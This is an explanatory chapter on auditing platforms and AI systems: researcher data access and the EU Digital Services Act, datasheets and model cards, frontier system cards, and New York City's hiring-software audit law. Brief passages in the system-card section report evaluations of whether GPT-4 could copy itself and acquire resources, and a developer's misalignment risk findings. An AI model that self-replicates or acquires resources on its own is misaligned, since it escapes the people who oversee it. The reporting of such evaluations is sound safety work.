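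AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, studied Instagram, a Facebook subsidiary, using a browser add-on that recorded what appeared in the feeds of some 1,500 volunteers. It reported in 2020 that posts with pictures of women in underwear or swimwear were 54 percent more likely to appear in those feeds. Facebook called the study flawed. In May 2021 it told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and European data protection law, because a volunteer's feed contains posts by people who have not consented. AlgorithmWatch answered that it deleted those people's data as soon as they reached its server. But it closed the project in July, saying that it could not risk a legal fight with a company of Facebook's size. Facebook denied having threatened to sue.

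No court examined either dispute, so it is unclear whether Facebook would have won. An extension that records feeds resembles Kogan's quiz in one respect, because one person's consent exposes data about others. But Kogan obtained the data through a channel Facebook had built for app developers, and the damage came from what he did with it afterwards. Deleting the data promptly and having an outsider check the extension's code would address much of the danger without letting the audited company decide who may audit it.

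Platforms later raised similar objections to the European Union's rules on data access, according to Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. They called their data highly sensitive and said that researchers would handle them carelessly. In a keynote that Bruns reports, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, observed that the same companies regularly sell these data.

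### X sues its critics

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its main data feed, which academics had used for years. It then sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on the platform. CCDH had scraped some posts and obtained other data through another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a commercial tool for monitoring social media. X alleged breach of contract and violations of the CFAA, among other things, and sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of the reports.

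X did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that the reports were false. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute, the ACLU and the EFF, a digital rights group, argued that a company should not be able to use a contract claim to collect damages for harm to its reputation. Judge Charles Breyer broadly agreed and dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. He rejected the computer-crime claim partly because X had not shown the technological harm, such as damaged systems or data, that *Van Buren* had associated with the statute.

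X appealed. Nayar, writing for EFF, says several organisations then asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. Even if the ruling stands, scraping that a platform forbids could still be unlawful in other cases. Breyer objected to the kind of loss X claimed, so a platform with more ordinary losses, such as the cost of overloaded servers, would have a better case. X has since tried to set damages in advance. Its terms from November 2024 demand $15,000 for every million posts that someone views beyond the first million in a day. Many audits need far fewer posts, but a small nonprofit might still hesitate to test the clause in court.

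Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said, fairly, that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture because it counted reactions such as likes and shares but not how many people had seen a post. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, includes view counts but is open only to approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, which excludes most newsrooms. The researchers who objected had little basis for a lawsuit in the US, because no US law required Meta to provide the data.

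### Access by right in Europe

Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, describe earlier independent research on platforms as work in a legal grey zone. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, gives some researchers an enforceable right to data. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Two paragraphs of Article 40 set out separate routes:

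| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Already public, such as posts and their like counts | Not public, such as records of how a platform tested a new feature |
| Who may apply | Academics and researchers at nonprofit bodies | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
| Who vets the application | The platform | National regulators |

Under either route, the project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and human rights. Discrimination counts as a human rights harm, so an audit of how a platform distributes job advertisements should qualify. Researchers don't have to live in the EU, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the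 data the project needs.

A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the DSA in each member state. The coordinator in the researcher's own country can give an initial assessment, but the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the decision. If that coordinator approves the researcher and the project, it sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform may do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of meeting the request, which the coordinator can accept or reject.

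A platform therefore cannot refuse an approved request because it dislikes the research or expects bad publicity, which puts researchers in a much better position than the NYU team. It can still argue about trade secrets, which might cover much of what an auditor of a ranking algorithm wants to see. It can also argue about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, notes that neither the DSA nor its implementing rules define the word, and finds that platforms prefer to interpret it as aggregated, anonymised figures in datasets they have already prepared.

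No one could use the route to non-public data until detailed rules were in place. The European Commission adopted them in a delegated act on 2 July 2025, which CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* calls a long-awaited milestone. The rules took effect that October and require platforms to publish catalogues of their data, because outsiders can hardly request a dataset they don't know exists. According to Weller, the catalogues were still "highly superficial" in September 2026, and researchers had to guess what to ask for.

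### Applications and fines

By the time of that keynote, almost eleven months after the rules took effect, the coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data. They were reviewing each one closely and sending researchers several rounds of questions. Applicants need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and security that meets international standards. Researchers comparing platforms must apply separately for each one. Some of this caution is reasonable, given what happened with Kogan's data, and the first applications under any new law are likely to be slow. Still, a researcher who wanted to study an election in 2026 would have done better to recruit volunteers than to apply for the data.

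Requests for public data have a longer but mixed record. Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger reported in 2024 that researchers faced significant hurdles and that the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying. In 2026 many applications were still failing or awaiting a decision, and platforms disagreed about which data were public. The exact success rate is uncertain because much of the independent evidence comes from a tracker to which researchers voluntarily report their experiences, and those with a complaint may be more likely to report. Bruns noted in March 2026 that platforms now give the EU their own counts of requests received and approved. These counts should make it possible to check the tracker.

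The European Commission has started to act against platforms that obstruct researchers. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. On 5 December it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The three violations were restricting researchers' access to data, using misleading blue checkmarks, and keeping a poor archive of advertisements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had stopped researchers from collecting data independently and had made its own application process unnecessarily difficult.

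The law allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called X's fine lower than expected. The changes X agreed to afterwards may matter more to auditors than the fine. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X promised eligible researchers free access to public data and faster decisions on their applications. X also promised to stop forbidding them to scrape public data, which it had sued CCDH partly for doing. This amounts to a limited safe harbor, a protection researchers have also sought for testing AI models.

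The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 but told X to take account of the Board's concerns. It gave X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an external audit.

In August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT under the DSA. Bruns notes that it treated ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. Obligations begin four months after designation, so researchers should be able to request data about ChatGPT from about the end of 2026, though their requests will join the same queue.

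### Visas

The US government regards parts of the DSA as censorship of Americans and has acted against some people who work on platform harms. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa bans for foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". That December the State Department named five Europeans: Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the DSA; two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; the head of the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of CCDH. CCDH's reports relied on data collected from platforms, so although none of the five was an algorithm auditor in the narrow sense, other foreign researchers could reasonably wonder whether their own work would lead to a visa ban.

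The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include people who study platforms from outside, sued over the visa policy. Raymond (2026) reports in *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers* that Judge James Boasberg blocked the government from enforcing it on 14 July 2026. Boasberg found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, and that researchers could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation".

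Ahmed, who lives in the United States, had filed his own suit to stop the government from detaining and deporting him. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed it on 8 September. She said that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She kept an earlier order protecting him in force for five more business days so he could appeal.

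## From model cards to system cards

Outsiders can audit only what they can access, so some researchers asked developers to publish standard information about their own data and models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced a form for datasets, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced one for models. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, worked on both. Five years later, OpenAI credited model cards as an inspiration for the "system card" it published with GPT-4, which covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as bias.

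### Datasheets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru and colleagues wanted the same for datasets, because a flaw in the data can spread through a whole AI system much as a faulty capacitor can spoil a circuit. They sorted their questions into seven groups:

1. Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
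2. Composition: what the data represent, what is missing or wrong, and how large any subpopulations are, such as age groups.
3. Collection: how the creators got the data, what they paid the people who gathered them, and whether the people described in the data knew and consented.
4. Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data.
5. Uses: which tasks the dataset suits, and which it doesn't.
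6. Distribution: who may have the dataset, and under what licence.
7. Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how long the creators may keep personal data.

Honest answers to the third group would have exposed the lack of consent behind IBM's collection of Flickr faces.

Gebru and colleagues tested their drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the form. After lawyers reviewed the draft, the researchers stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. People still fill in the easy parts first. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators who posted datasets publicly most often described uses and motivation, and gave the least information,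 often none, about collection and processing.

### Model cards

A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a program that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer reports | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Finding smiling photos; not judging emotions |
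| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; skin type relevant but not labelled |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and why the developer chose them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Data used for testing | Part of a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | Another part of that set |
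| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Errors by age, by gender and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests needed | No results by race or skin type |

*Gender Shades* had shown that results for single groups can hide a problem that appears only where groups overlap. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

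Splitting the smile detector's results in this way showed that many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. A second sample card covered a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. After launch, users discovered that its first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The developers might have found the fault first if they had prepared a card with group results.

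Developers choose which groups and error rates to report on a model card, and no result counts as a failure. They also don't have to reveal proprietary methods, and the toxicity card lists its training data as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended using cards alongside other checks, including third-party audits.

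### An audit inside the company

Several of the same researchers, most of them at Google, then designed an audit that would use these documents. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, objected that outside audits usually come after a product has already harmed people. In their framework, a company's own employees check a product before launch against the ethical principles the company has declared. They named it SMACTR after its five stages:

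| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could affect | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building it, how, and how it might fail | Map of the people involved; findings from staff interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather development records and get missing ones written | Checklist; datasheets; model cards |
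| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | Final risk analysis; plan for fixes; design history; summary report |

Raji and colleagues applied the stages to two hypothetical products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It worked less well for some groups, but the company could retrain it on more varied faces and then release it. The other was a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death, so an audit might lead the company to delay or cancel the project.

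Raji and colleagues also raised a question that model cards leave open: how small a difference in error rates between groups has to be for a product to be acceptable. They offered no figure, but pointed out that safety engineers usually define how much risk is tolerable, and suggested developing similar standards for ethics. Developers of frontier models later set thresholds, though for dangerous capabilities.

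The obvious weakness of an internal audit is that the auditors work for the same company as the people they audit. Raji and colleagues warned that such an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation. The auditors also report mainly to colleagues, so the public still depends on what the company decides to release.

### The GPT-4 card

OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model in March 2023. A footnote credits "model cards and system cards", which the reference list in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) identifies as Mitchell and colleagues' paper and a 2022 proposal from Meta. OpenAI called its document a system card because it often covers safeguards around the model, such as usage policies and monitoring for abuse, as well as the model itself.

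The GPT-4 system card lists 12 areas of risk, including false statements, bias, privacy, weapons, cyberattacks and effects on the economy. Bias and weapons get similar space, about two pages and a page and a half respectively, but the bias section is mostly general warnings and examples. OpenAI reported, for instance, that some versions of the model hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. It also acknowledged that GPT-4 worked less well in some languages, but referred readers to the technical report for details. The section has no table of error rates by group, the central feature of a model card.

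The weapons section reports that testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and that in some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours without making the information less accurate. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not yet do so on its own. OpenAI did not compare any of these results with a threshold fixed in advance.

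OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from fairness to nuclear risk, to test GPT-4. It admitted that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably influenced what they looked for. In the examples it published, it removed the names of a dangerous chemical and of websites selling guns. It withheld much more about how it had made GPT-4, leaving the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report and citing both competition and safety.

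### The Claude Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 when it released the model on 22 September 2026. These documents have become much longer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews the card Anthropic had published three weeks earlier and gives its length as over 200 pages.

The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card covers catastrophic risks first and cyberattacks next. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons (a threshold it calls CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2), so it kept the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models. It also found no sign that AI had doubled the pace of its own development work for a sustained period. On bias, Anthropic reports only that results were broadly comparable to the previous Opus model's, and that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed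 on political prompts. The summary of the bias tests gives no figures for particular groups of people.

Developers still publish a standard document when they release a model, which was the basic idea in 2018. But a model card was meant to help people decide whether a model suited their purpose and worked for everyone it would affect, while Anthropic's summary mainly explains which safeguards the model needs. Part of the reason is that a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs, unlike a smile detector, so it has no short list of intended uses and no single error rate to split by age and sex. Developers could still report results by group, for example by testing whether a model gives equally good medical advice in different dialects.

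Other information has moved to separate documents. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which covers some of what a datasheet would, refers readers to the system card for information about the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, devotes about 60 pages to the risk that the company's models are misaligned. It also lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Raji and colleagues had wanted fixed standards of this kind, but a company can change the standards it sets for itself.

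Anthropic ran most of the tests summarised at the front of the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR, which was not paid, drafted a summary for the card that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. This claim is weaker than it may sound because METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

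### What developers withhold

Companies differ in how much they disclose. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies described tests without giving the results, though he said he understood why. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

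Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A report that specifies which steps in making a weapon a model explains well could help somebody build one. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores on the test meaningless. But companies do publish some unflattering findings. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

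But security doesn't justify every omission. Disclosing how long a tester had with a model, who paid for the work, or whether the developer could edit the report wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Readers need these facts to decide how far to trust a result, especially a finding that the model can't do something. OpenAI took a better approach with the dangerous chemical, deleting its name but still showing what the model had done.

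### Rules for reporting an audit

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report on an AI evaluation cover six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they tested, and for what purpose
- how they tested it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how the developer or client chose them, and who paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

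The auditors should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues drew these requirements from 25 earlier works in both traditions, including *Datasheets for Datasets*, the 2020 internal audit framework, and Shevlane and colleagues' paper on extreme risks. They recommend redacting confidential details.

They then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. Descriptions of what the testers examined averaged 1.25, access and resources 0.35, and the selection and payment of auditors 0.15. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting was inconsistent even within one company. The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. For example, a report would get full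 marks for review if it stated that nobody reviewed the tests and explained why.

The lowest scores are for facts that developers have the least security reason to withhold, and these omissions are easy to fix. Three METR reports in the sample scored 0 on selection and payment, whereas METR's 2026 summary opens with a note that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text.

Other researchers want to standardise how developers report evaluation results. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated place for safety evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) supplies a working tool that combines 101,843 results for 5,816 models. The tool flags both missing documentation and scores that readers can't properly compare.

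Fairness audits need fuller reporting too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) simulates audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods changed the recommendation in 37.3 percent of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label in place and only a new random seed, which selected a different data sample, changed it in 53.8 percent. A reader who saw only the first figure would blame the missing labels for changes that are mostly noise.

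Tomar's proposed standard has nine fields, including this kind of baseline, the methods the auditor considered, and the effects on combined groups such as Black women. One method in the simulations often narrowed the gaps between races or sexes, but it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-served combined group. An audit that reported only the narrower gap would have made this look like an improvement.

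## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring software audited every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, the employer decides whether its software needs an audit, and the auditor depends on the employer or the software's vendor for data, whereas the auditors of COMPAS and of face analysis software chose their own targets and found their own data.

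### What employers must do

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. It doesn't cover software that only searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out the duties. Before an employer uses such a tool to fill a job based at an office in the city, an independent auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including where the data came from and how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and tell them which qualities it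 will assess.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation every day at the top rate. They found the true cost hard to predict because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If two employers buy the same software, and one ranks applicants mainly by its score while the other gives equal weight to the score and an interview, only the first needs an audit.

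The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build or use the tool. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. An audit that the employer or vendor commissions is a second-party audit in Hartmann and colleagues' terms, even though the law calls the auditor independent.

### The impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the software advances 400 of the men and 240 of the women. The selection rates are 40 percent for men and 30 percent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Auditors must also calculate impact ratios for each racial or ethnic group and for combined groups such as Asian women.

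American employers usually compare this figure with the four-fifths rule, a guideline that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies use. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate in the example is below that threshold. The gap doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that the software measures something the job requires.

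Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to set the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

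Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.33, can publish it and keep using the software. Publication was meant to lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results and employers to look for fairer tools. But other discrimination laws still apply, so a low ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may consider it safer for a client to break the city's law than to publish such a figure.

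The federal part of that threat may have weakened since. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the Trump administration took office, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, on which the four-fifths rule is based.

### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

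The students found no audit for about 95 percent of these employers, but those employers were not necessarily all breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may use it without having heard of the law. It may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or still be waiting for an auditor. It may have an unpublished audit, or one on a page that is too hard to find. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications.

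Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they can't tell which employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools, but not for jobs in New York. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

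The finding that 5 percent of employers posted audits may overstate how common publication was. Most employers in the study had hired Cornell graduates, so they were not typical, and the researchers deliberately included some that they already knew had published audits. Applicants also had trouble finding and using the audits. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through 19 pages on average, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

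### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of a particular tool and job. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Two of the six researchers work at the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

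Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53 percent of audits. The results differ partly because the first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues also examined a much larger and later collection of audits. All the low ratios they found involved race, or race and sex combined.

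Neither figure is a good estimate for hiring software in general, because employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. People who work in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues in interviews, cited by Wright and colleagues, that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down. The employer did not explain why and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

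In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was also unknown, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to guess the missing information. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much it could affect the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the earlier example, suppose there were also 200 applicants of unknown sex, all counted as women. If the software rejected all 200, the women's selection rate would be 240 out of 1,000, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If it advanced all 200, the rate would be 440 out of 1,000, and the ratio would rise to 1.10.

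Under this assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a worst case. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure was 28 percent. The true share could be lower still, because both calculations assume the least favorable outcome for each group.

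The city also lets auditors use data that has little to do with the employer. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of other companies' applicants. After that, it has to add its own data to the audit, but readers usually can't tell how much of the total came from that employer. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. Some auditors gave random scores to imaginary applicants, so the results will look fair whatever the software does.

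The vendor often has better data. Most employers lease their hiring software, and the city made employers responsible for the audit because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Groves and colleagues' interviewees described trouble getting the data they needed. According to Wright and colleagues, the employer and its auditor typically can't see the vendor's training data or how the software works. An auditor who has the outcomes and each applicant's race and sex can still calculate an impact ratio, but will struggle to explain a low one or advise the employer how to fix it.

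### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was an odd choice to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that the department had received no new resources for enforcement when the law passed and had received few complaints since.

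In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, to test how it handled complaints about hiring software. In 75 percent of the calls, operators misdirected the complaint and it never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers were breaking the law.

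The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditors' independence and the data they had used. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. If employers that had at least tried to comply had this many potential violations, checking only published audits will miss the worst offenders.

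The Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations itself but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood that it could act only on complaints. The department had also made little use of the city's technology office, which had offered to help it judge whether the law covered a given tool.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to train staff, track complaints and have vendors or employers demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why so few people complain or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had flagged. Timko and Schmidt's account is the more detailed of the two, but they write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and would gain from stricter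 enforcement.

### A new commissioner

The department has since become larger and more aggressive. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the Council that the new budget allowed for 561 staff, the most in the department's history. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning the law firm WilmerHale sent its clients that November, describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. It advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

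The department's enforcement of Local Law 144 itself shows less sign of change. Levine's testimony in May lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, but none over hiring software. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The page explained how to report an employer, but had no central collection of audits. The New York City Council's *To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), a separate local law, requires research into how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties.

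### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses a superficial audit to make its product look fair. Gerchick and colleagues found claims that fit this description. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't show how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and rated every result green on a traffic-light scale. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues never saw it publish a failing result.

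These claims were unjustified, but the employers and auditors don't deserve all the blame. Only a small part of what Gerchick and colleagues criticised seems to have broken the city's rules. The rules allowed auditors to pool data, leave out any group that made up less than 2 percent of the sample, and use the median score.

The best defence of the law is that, though weak, it has created means by which it could be improved. Wright and colleagues credit it with creating a market for algorithm auditors and giving the public more information about hiring tools. By late 2024 at least 11 firms had produced audits. Gerchick and colleagues turned the results into an open dataset, and the department used the researchers' lists for its own checks. Almost everything outsiders know about the failings of these audits comes from documents the law prompted companies to publish.

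The defence is stronger for the data than for the auditors. An auditor who needs no licence and whose client can hire someone else has a commercial reason to be lenient. Anyone writing audit rules for frontier AI developers faces the same problem. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. They could not tell whether anything similar had happened in New York.

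Gerchick and colleagues propose a simple improvement. Employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. Employers can now replace last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. A public archive would save researchers a great deal of work, but it wouldn't solve null compliance, because an employer could still decide that the law didn't cover its software and submit nothing. Nobody can tell whether the law has made hiring in New York fairer until the city fixes this by making employers declare which hiring tools they use and explain why any of them is exempt.

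### Other states

Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, covering areas such as housing and lending as well as jobs. As passed, it required companies to assess the risks of their own systems but not to hire an outside auditor. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, which gave them another session to amend it.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

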